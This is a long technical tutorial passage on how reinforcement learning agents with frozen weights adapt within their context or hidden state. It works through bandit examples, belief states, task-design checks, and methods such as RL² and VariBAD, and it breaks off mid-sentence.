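# How agents with frozen weights learn at test time, and how to test for it

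## What can change in an agent when its weights cannot

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, now usually a neural network, improves by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many repetitions, a training procedure adjusts the network to collect more reward. When training ends, engineers fix the network's parameters and put it to use, and the agent normally stops improving.

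Some agents keep improving at a new task even when their weights are frozen, so that their tenth attempt is better than their first. The weights are the same at both attempts, so something else must have changed. In a recurrent network, which feeds part of its own output back into itself, the change is in the activations carried from one step to the next. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, it is in the context window, which is the input the network reads before each output. Researchers have called this ability meta-reinforcement learning and, in more recent work on transformers, in-context reinforcement learning.

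### A fixed function with a growing input

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, writes it as π(a | s), the probability of taking action a when the world is in state s. In a neural network the rule depends on the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and θ stands for all of them together. For an agent whose weights stay put, Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, write

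π_θ(a | o, C), with θ fixed at test time.

Here o is the current observation and C is the context, which consists of earlier observations, actions and rewards, or a summary of them. This function returns the same probabilities whenever o and C are the same. But C is longer at the tenth step than at the first, so the output can differ even when o and the weights do not.

Whatever the agent carries from step to step, other than its weights, is its internal state. A recurrent network carries a vector of activations, h, and refreshes it by a fixed rule:

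hₜ = f_θ(hₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁).

A recurrent network computes its new hidden vector h from the old one, the new observation, the last action and the last reward. Since h has a fixed size, it cannot hold everything, so the network has to learn in training what to keep. A transformer keeps the record itself, as far back as its context window reaches. When the window is full, some of the record has to be removed or compressed, and Run and Ding treat the choice of what to keep, compress or retrieve as a policy in its own right.

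Jensen showed h changing in a small recurrent network as it played a slot machine with two arms, while the network's parameters stayed fixed. The activations started at the same point whatever the payout odds were, then drifted over the following pulls to different regions for different odds. The agent's choices settled on the better arm, more slowly when the two arms' odds were close.

A task is one environment with particular hidden facts, such as which slot machine arm pays best or where a maze's exit is. A task distribution is the set of possible tasks and their probabilities. The agent may get several trials, or attempts, at one task. The environment resets after each trial, but the agent's internal state carries over until the experimenter wipes it, so on its second run through a maze, the agent can use what it saw on its first. A lifetime is all the steps between one wipe and the next,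 and is usually spent on a single task. A slot machine has nothing to reset, and each pull is a trial.

Papers use different terms for lifetimes and trials. *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) calls a lifetime an episode, a word that other papers use for a single trial. To judge a claim that an agent with frozen weights learns at test time, a reader first needs to know what the experimenters reset and when.

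Change happens at two speeds. In the outer loop, a training algorithm draws tasks from the distribution, lets the agent live through a lifetime in each, and adjusts the weights along the way. Running this over many tasks is meta-training. It looks for weights that maximise

J(θ) = E_task [ E( r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T ) ],

the total reward over a lifetime of T steps, averaged over chance within the task and over tasks. The sum includes the early, ignorant steps, so weights that let the agent find its feet quickly score higher than weights that get there late. In the inner loop, which runs within one lifetime, only the internal state and the behaviour change.

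*A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (Huisman, van Rijn and Plaat, 2020) describes the same two levels for meta-learning in general, but its evaluation procedure lets a model update its parameters for each task at the inner level. The term "meta-learning" can therefore apply whether or not the weights change during a test. A frozen evaluation rules out such changes by testing the model on new tasks without updating any weights.

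### Why the last observation is not enough

An agent needs C only if its current observation leaves something out. The standard model of a fully visible world is the Markov decision process, in which the next state and the expected reward depend only on the current state and action, so the past adds no information. If the agent has an unlimited horizon and discounts later rewards, some fixed mapping from states to actions is optimal from every starting state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) credits this result to Howard.

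Under partial observability, the agent sees only part of the state, and that guarantee no longer holds. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. If the robot maps its latest observation directly to an action, it must do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same.

An agent that chooses each action from its current observation alone can earn arbitrarily less reward than one that sees the true state. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan prove this in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* with a world of two states that look identical. In the first state, action A earns R and moves the agent to the second. In the second, action B earns R and moves it back. The wrong action loses R and leaves the agent where it was. An agent that could see the state would earn R at every step.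 One that always picks the same action earns R at most once and loses R at every step after that, and one that picks by tossing a fair coin averages zero. Even the coin-tossing agent therefore falls short by an average of R per step, and R can be any size.

The remedy is memory, and its ideal form is the belief state, which gives a probability for each possible state of the world. The agent revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every action and observation. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with four squares in a row. The third square is the goal, and the other three look the same. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into a wall leaves the agent in place. The agent starts on one of the three plain squares, each with probability 1/3. It moves east and does not see the goal, so the probabilities for the first, second and fourth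 squares become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. It moves east again and still does not see the goal, so they become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. Although both observations were the same, the agent now has good reason to move west, because it is probably on the fourth square. If the belief state is computed correctly, no further detail about the past would raise the agent's expected reward.

Meeting a new task is a special case of this. The agent may see perfectly well where it stands and still not know which environment it is standing in, and that hidden fact usually holds for the whole lifetime. If ξ labels the possible tasks, the belief after context C is, in Run and Ding's notation,

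b(ξ) = p(ξ | C) ∝ p(ξ) × ∏ p_ξ(o′, r | o, a).

The formula multiplies the probability of task ξ before any evidence by how probable each observed consequence would be if ξ were the true task. To act well, a network needs some computation with the same effect, but it need not store b in this form.

### Two arms, ten pulls

The smallest useful example is a slot machine with two arms, A and B. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.9 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.1; otherwise, they pay nothing. A coin toss that the agent does not see decides which arm has which probability at the start of the lifetime, and the agent then has ten pulls. According to Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, the name "two-armed bandit" first appeared in a 1956 paper by Bradt and colleagues, where it described a problem in which the player knows the two probabilities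 but not which arm has which. Wang and colleagues used the same probabilities as in our example, 0.9 and 0.1, as the "easy" setting for their trained networks.

An agent without memory has the same input at every pull, so its policy is a single number, the probability q of pulling A. Its expected reward per pull is 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) if A is the good arm and 0.1q + 0.9(1 − q) if B is. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is 0.5 per pull, or 5 over ten pulls, whatever q is. Training can only change q, so it cannot raise this total.

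Now give the agent memory and this fixed rule: pull A once, keep it if it paid, otherwise switch to B for good. The first pull is a guess and earns 0.5 on average. Suppose it pays. Before the pull the probability that A was the good arm was 0.5. By Bayes' rule it is now

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

The next pull of A therefore pays with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the first pull fails, the same calculation gives a 0.9 probability that B is the good arm, so a pull of B pays with probability 0.82. Either way, the remaining nine pulls earn an average of 0.82 each, and the expected total is 0.5 + 9 × 0.82 = 7.88.

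The agent used the same rule at the first pull and the tenth. As a function of C, the rule is to pull A if the history is empty or opens with a win on A, and to pull B if it opens with a loss on A. The gain of 2.88 over the agent without memory comes entirely from the input.

The rule above never recovers from a misleading first pull, which happens one time in ten and lowers the expected number of wins by 0.8 on each later pull. An agent that keeps updating can recover. In this game, a win on A or a loss on B multiplies the odds that A is the good arm by nine, and a loss on A or a win on B divides them by nine. Two wins on A bring the probability that A is good to 81/82, about 0.99, while a win and then a loss on A bring it back to 0.5. The agent's entire belief state is a single whole number, the count of results favouring A minus the count favouring B. Feldman (1962), in *Contributions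 to the "Two-Armed Bandit" Problem*, proved that the best policy for problems of this form is always to pull the arm that is more probably the good one. Here, that policy picks the good arm with probability 0.9 on the second pull, 0.972 on the fourth and 0.999 on the tenth.

| Policy | Expected reward in ten pulls |
|---|---|
| Any policy without memory | 5.00 |
| Let the first pull decide | 7.88 |
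| Keep count and pull the likelier arm | 8.38 |
| Know the good arm from the start | 9.00 |

The example is easy in that the agent never has to give up reward to learn something. A loss on the bad arm is exactly as informative as a win on the good one, so the agent learns the same amount whichever arm it pulls. Success here shows that an agent uses evidence, but not that it would seek evidence out.

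### Reward as training signal, reward as input

Reward can play two roles in such a system, and mixing them up causes much confusion. In the outer loop, reward is a training signal that the algorithm uses to adjust the weights, and the agent need not observe it. Within a lifetime, reward can also be an input that the agent observes like any other part of its environment.

Wang and colleagues used reward both to update the weights in training and as an input to the agent. When they removed only the reward input, performance fell to chance, even when one arm gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Reward still drove the weight updates, but the resulting policy, like the agent without memory, had no way to tell a winning arm from a losing one.

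An agent can also use reward as input without having been trained on it. The keep-or-switch rule was never trained, and it works only because it reads the payouts. Algorithm distillation, one of the methods that Run and Ding survey, trains a network to imitate another learning algorithm's progress from its recorded histories, but the history the network reads can still include rewards. So "this agent learns from reward" can mean either that reward was used to train its weights or that it reads reward as input. Once the weights are frozen, only reward as input can affect what the agent does. The agent can also use other information, such as the location of a maze's exit once it has seen it, without receiving any reward.

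### What counts as learning at test time

As a working definition, an agent learns at test time if its weights stay fixed and its behaviour on the task improves because of evidence it met during the lifetime. Run and Ding define in-context reinforcement learning in nearly the same way, as a fixed-parameter model using its interaction history to infer the structure of the task and choose better actions. Fine-tuning during the test falls outside the definition because it changes the weights.

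The word "because" rules out agents whose reward rises without their responding to anything. For example, suppose an agent simply alternates A, B, A, B in the two look-alike states of Singh and colleagues. If it is equally likely to start in either state, it averages zero on the first step and earns R on every step after that. Its reward curve goes up while its weights stay fixed, but it is only following a schedule, and would follow the same one if the payouts were random. Anybody who looked only at the average reward would mistake this for learning.

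To catch such cases one changes the evidence and holds everything else still. Run and Ding call this the decisive test: pair the same observation with two different valid contexts, C and C′, and see whether the policy shifts in the direction they imply. They measure the shift as

Δ(o; C, C′) = D( π_θ(· | o, C) ‖ π_θ(· | o, C′) ),

where D is some distance between probability distributions over actions. The alternating agent scores zero when the two contexts differ only in their payouts. The keep-or-switch rule scores the maximum, since it pulls A after a win on A and B after a loss.

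A large shift is not sufficient either, as Run and Ding point out. If the rule is reversed, so that the agent abandons A when it paid and keeps it when it did not, the shift is as large as before. But every later pull pays with probability 0.18, and the ten-pull total drops to 0.5 + 9 × 0.18 = 2.12, well below what the agent without memory earns. The evidence changes this agent's behaviour but makes it worse, whereas the definition requires improvement, which means more reward on the task that the evidence points to.

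Some would not call it learning even when an agent passes the test, arguing that the agent only runs a program that training has already written. Whether they are right depends on what computation the frozen network performs.

### Fixed-weight learners before deep reinforcement learning

The idea that a network might learn without changing its weights predates the agents that made it well known. In *Fixed-weight networks can learn* (1990), Cotter and Conwell proved that recurrent networks with fixed weights can approximate the weight-changing learning algorithms of the time. They demonstrated this by converting a network that learned by backpropagation, the standard method of computing weight changes from errors, into one whose weights stayed fixed. In *Learning algorithms and fixed dynamics* (1991), they made the more general point that a learning algorithm is equivalent to a dynamical system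 whose equations have fixed coefficients.

When an agent's weights are frozen, its activations can still change, and they can store what it learns. Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001), in *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, describe how to convert a single connection with a changing weight into a network with fixed weights. An ordinary connection multiplies a signal x by a weight w, and a learning rule computes the new w from the signals, the error and the old w. That rule is a function, so a small network can approximate it. If that network's output is fed back to its input, the old value of w keeps circulating as a signal. A unit that multiplies x by the circulating w then replaces the original connection. The enlarged network can learn without changing its weights, because w is now an activation and the remaining weights encode the learning rule. Younger, Conwell and Cotter (1999),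 in *Fixed-weight on-line learning*, had compared storage in weights and in activations to long-term and short-term memory.

Designing such networks by hand is laborious, and evolutionary search takes too much computation when they are large. *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent* (Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell, 2001) starts from the observation that any recurrent network with random weights is already a learning machine, though a very poor one, and that ordinary gradient descent might improve it. The network in the paper received sequences of examples, each from a different mathematical function. At every step it received a new input x(j) and the correct answer to the previous one, y(j − 1), and had to produce y(j). It was not given y(j) as an input because it would have copied it to the output. The correct answers set the direction of the weight updates and also reached the network,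 one step late, as evidence about the function. Reward has much the same two roles in the later agents.

Several standard recurrent designs failed at this. Only the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which has special cells for holding information over many steps, succeeded. After training, an LSTM with 5,373 weights could approximate a new quadratic function of two variables, set by six random coefficients, from 35 examples. Younger and colleagues also examined what the memory cells held. A network trained on the sixteen possible logic functions of two inputs represented each function with its own four-digit binary code. One trained on a family of curves with three adjustable parameters held three continuous values. In both cases, the form of the internal state matched what varied from task to task.

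These networks still received the correct answer at every step, and nothing they did affected which example came next. An agent pulling levers, by contrast, sees only the reward from the lever it chose, and its choices determine what evidence it collects. In 2016, Wang and colleagues and, in parallel, Duan and colleagues extended the method to this setting. They fed the network its last action and reward instead of the last correct answer, and trained it with deep reinforcement learning.

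## Choosing tasks that cannot be solved without finding something out

A badly chosen set of tasks can make learning at test time impossible or unnecessary, and no later test can correct that. In a suitable task, the best action depends on a fact that the agent cannot see at the start. This fact must differ from task to task and stay fixed long enough to be worth learning.

A task in which an agent must find the exit of a maze can fail to test learning at test time in several ways. If the exit is always in the same corner, training can store that location in the weights. If the agent can see the exit from the entrance, it has nothing to remember. If the exit moves after every trial, what the agent found in one trial doesn't help it in the next. If every corridor reaches the exit equally fast, the exit's location doesn't affect what the agent should do.

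The fixed fact can be quite abstract. Wang and colleagues also trained their network on two-armed bandits whose odds changed often in some lifetimes and rarely in others. The fact worth learning was the rate of change, and the trained agent gave recent payouts more weight when that rate was high.

### A check to run before training

Whether a set of tasks can show learning at all depends on three expected rewards per lifetime:

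- J₀, the best that any policy without memory, π(a | o), can earn;
- J_H, the best that any policy with the full history, π(a | o, C), can earn;
- J*, the best that an oracle can earn, meaning a policy with the same history that also knows which task it is in.

J₀ cannot exceed J_H, and J_H cannot exceed J*, the oracle's score. The difference J_H − J₀ is the most that memory can add. If it is zero, the tasks cannot show test-time learning, however good the agent. In that case, if J* also equals J₀, the hidden fact does not matter. If J* is higher, the fact matters, but discovering it lowers the score more than knowing it raises it.

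Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, study a bandit where this happens. One arm always pays 0. The other has an average payout μ that differs between tasks, following a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σ, and single pulls scatter around μ. The risky arm is usually a bad bet, but in some tasks it is the better one. Suppose for simplicity that there is no scatter, so one pull reveals μ. An agent that tries the risky arm once and then keeps the better arm for the rest of its T pulls expects to earn

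−1 + (T − 1) × E[max(μ, 0)].

With σ = 1 the expectation on the right is 0.083, so the trial pull is worthwhile only if the lifetime is at least 14 pulls. With σ = 0.5 it is 0.0042, and the shortest worthwhile lifetime is 237 pulls. With a shorter lifetime, the best policy is never to pull the risky arm, which requires no memory. Lange and Sprekeler trained LSTMs across a range of spreads, scatters and lifetimes, and the networks largely followed the theory. Some learned to explore, and others acquired a fixed habit of pulling the safe arm. A fixed habit can therefore be a correct response to the tasks rather than a failure of training.

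The floor and the ceiling cannot be calculated exactly for most large environments, so researchers estimate them by training agents that see less or more. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls an environment "memory improvable" if there is a gap between such agents' scores when other factors are roughly equal. Those other factors are hard to equalize. In some simulated walking tasks, recurrent networks that saw only the body's positions outscored memoryless networks that saw its full state. Network width and the number of environment copies run in parallel also affected the scores. Anyone who estimates J₀ and J* by training should therefore use the same algorithm, network size and settings for both.

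A memoryless agent can also set the floor too low. In the version of *Battleship* that Tao and colleagues use, the agent sees only whether its last shot hit, so without memory it will keep firing at squares it has already tried. An agent that sweeps the board in a fixed order avoids this and scores better, even though it ignores every hit and miss. A fairer floor is a policy that knows the time step and its own past actions but sees none of the evidence. If the best history-dependent policy also beats that floor, the difference must come from the evidence.

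### What the common families can reveal

Bandits are the easiest family to check because one can often compute all three scores. They also have established algorithms to compare against. One is Thompson sampling, which draws a set of odds at random, weighted by how probable each set is given the results so far, and pulls the arm that would be best if those odds were true. On two independent arms, the network of Wang and colleagues lost less reward than Thompson sampling but more than a near-optimal method based on Gittins indices.

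Bandits can also reveal which regularities an agent has absorbed from its training tasks. Wang and colleagues trained some networks on linked arms, where one arm's odds determine the other's, and some on independent arms. On each type of task, the networks trained on that type did better. Another of their bandits, with eleven arms and five pulls, requires the agent to give up immediate reward to get information. One of the first ten arms pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh pays between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount identifies the arm that pays 5. An agent that always chooses the highest expected immediate reward searches among the first ten arms and expects 11 in total. Pulling the eleventh arm first lowers the expected reward on that pull by 0.85 but raises the expected total to 20.55, and the trained network did this.

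Training may not close a large gap between J₀ and J_H. In *First-Explore, then Exploit*, Norman and Clune (2023) built a bandit in which the first arm always gives a reward of 0.5 and the others average 0 across tasks, although the best of them usually gives more than 0.5. Over 100 pulls, Thompson sampling earned 123.3. Of five recurrent agents trained to maximise total reward, four pulled only the first arm and earned 50. Norman and Clune's explanation is that an agent early in training cannot yet use what it finds, so exploring lowers its reward and training suppresses exploration. When they cut the first arm's reward to 0, the same training method did well.

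The Harlow task comes from a 1949 study of monkeys. The animal chooses between two unfamiliar objects, one of which covers food. The same object is rewarded on every trial, but the two swap sides at random, so the agent has to link the outcome to the object rather than to its last movement. In the version by Wang and colleagues, the objects are photographs, choosing the correct one gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one −1, and the test photographs come from a set the network never saw in training. The trained network chose correctly from the second trial on. This shows that an agent can learn from a single outcome but, as in the two-arm example, it does not show that the agent looks for information.

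| Tasks | Without memory | With full history | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two arms at 0.9 and 0.1, ten pulls | 5.00 | 8.38 | 9.00 |
| Safe and risky arm (σ = 1, no scatter), ten pulls | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| The same, 100 pulls | 0 | 7.25 | 8.33 |
| Eleven arms, one informative, five pulls | 7.00 | 20.55 | 25.00 |
| Harlow task, ten trials | 0 | 9 | 10 |

Mazes with a hidden goal add movement and longer delays. Wang and colleagues discuss one with a fixed layout, where the goal sits in one of four alcoves and moves between lifetimes. A trained recurrent agent took about 100 steps to first reach the goal and about 30 on later visits. A network without memory showed no such drop. The first visit is therefore a baseline for the later ones. But a faster second visit does not show that reward caused the change, since seeing the goal could be enough.

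In other worlds the hidden fact is a set of rules. XLand 2.0 is a large example, and Alchemy (Wang, King et al., 2021) is a smaller one that is easier to analyse. Alchemy is a video game in which the player dips stones into potions to make them more valuable. Each potion's effect depends on a hidden "chemistry", which stays fixed for ten trials and then changes. Some regularities hold in every chemistry; for instance, red and green potions always have opposite effects.

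The designers know how the game generates chemistries, so they could program the reference players. An oracle that knew the chemistry scored 288.5. An "ideal observer", which started without knowing the chemistry and updated a belief state over all the possibilities, scored 284.4, so having to discover the chemistry lowered the score by only 4.1 points. A player that used potions at random until a stone reached top value scored 145.7. The two trained agents scored 140.2 and 156.2, close to the random player's score, even though their memory carried over between trials.

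Wang, King and colleagues then examined the better agent to find the cause. Its actions had exposed most of the chemistry, but it used no fewer potions in the last trial than in the first. It did no better on a version without graphics, but when they added the true chemistry to its input in that version, its score rose almost to the ideal observer's. So the agent could use the chemistry when it was given, but did not work it out from evidence it had already produced. A plain bandit task could not have separated these two abilities as clearly.

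### Exploration without an exploration bonus

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, varied two of the requirements: how long the hidden fact lasts and how much the agent can remember. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small pre-trained language model, on three-armed bandits and on Frozen Lake, a grid where the agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. In the grid, reaching the goal in t steps earned a reward of 1/t. After every trial, the task changed with probability 1/n, so each task lasted n trials on average.

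The training method was Q-learning. The network predicts how much discounted reward will follow each action, and training moves each prediction towards the reward received plus the discounted prediction for the best next action. At test time the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. It receives no bonus for trying new things. But the training data came from recorded play with uniformly random actions, so the network did not have to find informative experience itself during training.

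Rentschler and Roberts scaled the scores so that 0 is random play and 1 is an oracle:

| Mean block length n | Agent, bandit | Thompson sampling, bandit | Agent, Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.614 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.339 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.092 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.066 | −0.050 |

When the task changes after every trial (n = 1), the bandit score of 0.043, with a margin of error of 0.130, is indistinguishable from random play, as expected from the third requirement. Context length mattered as much. At n = 30, the bandit agent still scored 0.547 with a context of 64 tokens (the units of text the model reads), but −0.052 with 32. A longer context did not always raise the score, which was 0.792 with 256 tokens and 0.704 with 1,024. In Frozen Lake, where one trial fills many more tokens, the score had already dropped from 0.670 to 0.120 when the context shrank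 from 1,024 tokens to 256.

The third condition Rentschler and Roberts expected to be necessary was that training credits an action with rewards in later trials. They removed this credit by setting the discount between trials to zero. In the bandit, each prediction then covers only the next payout, so training doesn't favour a pull for the information it provides. They still saw no appreciable drop in bandit performance, though they report no score for this run. In Frozen Lake, the score fell from 0.670 to 0.408.

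Their explanation is "pseudo-Thompson sampling". A network that predicted each arm's average payout perfectly would always pick the arm that currently looks best and could get stuck on it. A transformer's predictions also vary with incidental details of a long, messy context. If they vary more when evidence is scarce, different arms will have the highest prediction early in a block, and the network will settle on one later. This resembles Thompson sampling, although nobody programmed any sampling. In the grid, a useful experiment takes a sequence of moves, and to imitate Thompson sampling the network would have to capture the spread of rewards far into the future. Rentschler and Roberts argue that the imitation is less accurate there, so training that rewards information for its later use still helps.

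Rentschler and Roberts support this by showing that the agent's choices on the same bandit varied across repeated runs at first, then became more uniform. That fits their account, but it would also fit a plain greedy learner. Each run began with a different random history, so even an agent that always chose the best-looking arm could differ from run to run until the evidence converged. They call the mechanism empirical and not theoretically established.

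A larger problem is that Rentschler and Roberts filled the context with experience from random actions before each test, but do not specify whether that experience came from the task under test. If it did, the agent started with evidence about every arm that it had not collected itself, and a high score would show that it uses information but not that it seeks any. If the experience came from other tasks, the agent had to recognise that it no longer applied, which is harder, and a high score would be stronger evidence of real exploration.

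An earlier paper by the same two researchers, *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver* (2025), gives reason to take the first possibility seriously. Their agent performed poorly on Frozen Lake unless they forced it to act randomly at first. They phased the random actions out over the first twenty trials. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the agent didn't explore the whole map. It avoided holes but walked the same loop until time ran out. One could settle the question for the later agent by running it with an empty context, with random experience from another task, and with random experience from the same task. Only the first two runs would test whether it finds things out for itself.

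### Design errors that remove the need to learn

The observation can reveal the hidden fact. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem in supervised learning. In its example, a network must report how far an object in a picture has turned from its standard pose. The network doesn't know the standard pose of a new object, so it needs a few solved examples. But if there are few training objects, it can learn to recognise each one and memorise its standard pose. It then does well in training while ignoring the examples, and fails on new objects.

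The same can happen to an agent if every training maze has its own wallpaper. Across all possible mazes, wallpaper may carry no information about the exit, so the check passes. But on the fifty training mazes, a memoryless policy can learn which exit goes with each wallpaper and score as well as the oracle. One should therefore compute J₀ on the training set as well as on the full distribution. For classification, Yin and colleagues describe a remedy: reshuffle the labels for each task, so that no fixed answer fits every task. The equivalent for mazes is to place the exit at random each time a wallpaper appears.

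Test tasks may also be training tasks with superficial changes. A maze with different colours, or a bandit with its arms renumbered, can look new but have the same solution. Alchemy has 167,424 possible chemistries, and the agents trained for 4.44 million episodes, so each chemistry came up about 26 times on average. Doing well there would have shown that an agent can work out which chemistry it faces, but not that it can cope with an unfamiliar one. New photographs in the Harlow task support a claim about new objects, but not about new rules. To support a broader claim, the tests must use values of the hidden fact that were held out of training, or change the structure of the task. Rentschler and Roberts changed the structure in their earlier paper, training on grids 3 to 5 squares wide and testing on grids 6 to 7 wide. The agent still improved with experience, though less.

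Finally, the task distribution may be so narrow that an agent can look up the answer. With only ten training mazes, an agent can use its first few steps to recognise which one it is in and then replay a stored route. Recognising the maze requires history, so the memoryless check does not catch this, and only testing on new mazes will.

Researchers best understand how many training tasks are enough for simple prediction problems, in which a model infers a linear rule from examples in its context. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), a model trained on 10 task prompts fitted them almost perfectly while its error on new ones rose. With 100 prompts, that error fell steadily. The range of the training tasks also matters, separately from their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) treats each task as a direction in space and varies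 how widely the training directions spread around a central one. Transformers handled tasks from the opposite side only when the training directions reached about 120 degrees from the centre, whatever the number of dimensions.

A varied training set does not give lasting protection against memorising either. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that transformers trained on enough tasks to generalise still drifted closer to the memorising solution as training continued. None of these three studies involved an agent that chooses its own evidence, so their thresholds do not carry over to mazes or bandits. A builder has to find the thresholds for those tasks by training agents on sets of different sizes and ranges, then testing each agent on tasks left out of every set.

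## Training an agent to adapt without weight updates

Suitable tasks make learning at test time possible, but training still has to find weights with which the agent uses its history well. One approach applies reinforcement learning to whole lifetimes. The other trains a network to predict actions from recorded lifetimes.

### Recurrent meta-reinforcement learning

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, named their method for its two levels: a slow reinforcement learning algorithm trains a network that then acts as a fast one. Wang and colleagues called the same basic procedure deep meta-reinforcement learning. In outline:

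```
repeat until the score stops rising:
    for each lifetime in a batch:
        draw a task from the task distribution
        set the hidden state h to its starting value
        for each trial in the lifetime:
            reset the environment but keep h
            for each step in the trial:
                feed in h, the observation, the last action
                    and the last reward
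                compute the new h and choose an action
                record the reward
    adjust the weights to raise the reward per lifetime
```

To test the agent, one runs the same loop on new tasks without the last line. The weights maximise

J(θ) = E_task [ E( r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_T ) ],

which is the objective from the first section with a discount γ, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The T steps cover all the trials in the lifetime. Duan and colleagues set γ to 0.99. Their terms can mislead, because they call a lifetime a "trial" and a single attempt an "episode".

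Duan and colleagues also gave their network a flag marking the end of each attempt, so it could distinguish a reset from a consequence of its last action. Wang and colleagues instead supplied the number of the current pull in their bandit experiments. This number helps because information is less useful when few pulls remain.

Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can adjust the weights. Duan and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far one update can change the policy. Wang and colleagues used advantage actor-critic, in which a second output predicts future reward and training raises the probability of actions that turn out better than predicted. For bandit problems, they used an LSTM with only 48 units.

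### The original bandit results

Both groups compared their networks with hand-designed bandit algorithms. The Gittins index gives each arm a number that combines its expected payout with the value of learning more about it. Pulling the arm with the highest index is optimal if the pulls never end and later rewards are discounted. Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms add a bonus to each arm's average payout, and the bonus shrinks as the agent pulls that arm more often. A greedy algorithm pulls the arm with the best average so far.

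In the bandits of Duan and colleagues, each arm paid 1 with its own probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The scores are total rewards averaged over 1,000 bandits:

| Pulls, arms | Random | Greedy | Thompson sampling | UCB | Gittins | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10, 50 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 100, 5 | 49.9 | 74.8 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
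| 100, 50 | 49.8 | 78.0 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 500, 5 | 249.8 | 380.6 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 500, 50 | 249.6 | 402.8 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The ten-pull results are a weak test of exploration, because the greedy algorithm does nearly as well as any other. At 100 pulls, RL² clearly beats greedy and about matches the Gittins index. It can score slightly higher than the index, which is not exactly optimal for a fixed number of pulls. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL²'s total reward is 24.8 lower than the index's.

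To find the cause of that shortfall, Duan and colleagues trained the same network by supervised learning to copy the Gittins method's choices. The trained network scored as well as the Gittins method. It could therefore implement a good enough algorithm, but reinforcement learning in the outer loop had failed to find one.

Wang and colleagues trained their network on 20,000 lifetimes, each with 100 pulls on two independent arms, then froze the weights and tested it on 300 new lifetimes. Its regret, the expected reward lost by not always pulling the best arm, was also lower than UCB's, and only the Gittins method did better. The published curve averages the best five of 100 randomly chosen settings, so a builder who trains once should expect a worse result. They selected those five on half the test lifetimes and scored them on the other half.

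The procedure also worked in mazes seen through a simulated camera. Duan and colleagues trained on 1,000 small mazes and tested on 1,000 others, with two trials in each. Successful paths to the target averaged 52.4 steps in the first trial and 39.1 in the second. But the agent sometimes lost track of the target and searched for it again. The averages come from the best training run, and performance varied greatly with the random initial weights.

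### Why the return must span the whole lifetime

The sum in J(θ) continues across trials, so an action can get credit for rewards it makes possible in later trials. In the eleven-armed bandit from the previous section, if training credited each pull only with its own payout, it would suppress the informative arm, because that arm's payout is 0.85 lower than an untested arm's.

Now let training also credit a pull with the later payouts, discounted by γ. Over five pulls, starting with the informative arm instead of searching the others one by one changes the expected return by

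−0.85 + 3.2γ + 2.8γ² + 2.4γ³ + 2γ⁴.

This is positive once γ exceeds about 0.22. Wang and colleagues used 0.8 for this task, which makes the informative arm better by 5.55.

It is easy to get this calculation wrong when programming. Ordinary reinforcement learning code stops adding up rewards when the environment resets. If a builder keeps the hidden state across resets but still stops the sum at each one, the agent can remember what it happened to find, but its training never rewards it for giving up reward in one trial to gain more in the next.

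*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that RL² encourages exploration only implicitly. Its objective has no exploration term, but an agent that must maximize its total reward over several trials does best to explore early. Crediting actions for rewards in later trials is not always necessary, though. Rentschler and Roberts's bandit agent did about as well without it.

### Agents that compute an explicit task belief

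Training does not require an RL² network's hidden state to represent anything in particular. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, train part of the agent to represent its uncertainty about the task. In principle, one could treat the environment's state and the agent's belief together as one larger state, then compute the policy that earns the most from there. This policy is called Bayes-optimal. It explores only as far as exploring raises the expected reward in the time left. Computing it exactly is infeasible for all but the smallest problems, so VariBAD approximates it with three networks:

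- The encoder, a recurrent network, reads the history and outputs a probability distribution q(m) over a short vector m that stands for the task.
- The decoder takes m, a state and an action, and predicts the next state and the reward.
- The policy takes the current state and the whole distribution q(m), including its spread, and chooses an action.

At each step t, training adjusts the encoder and decoder to maximise

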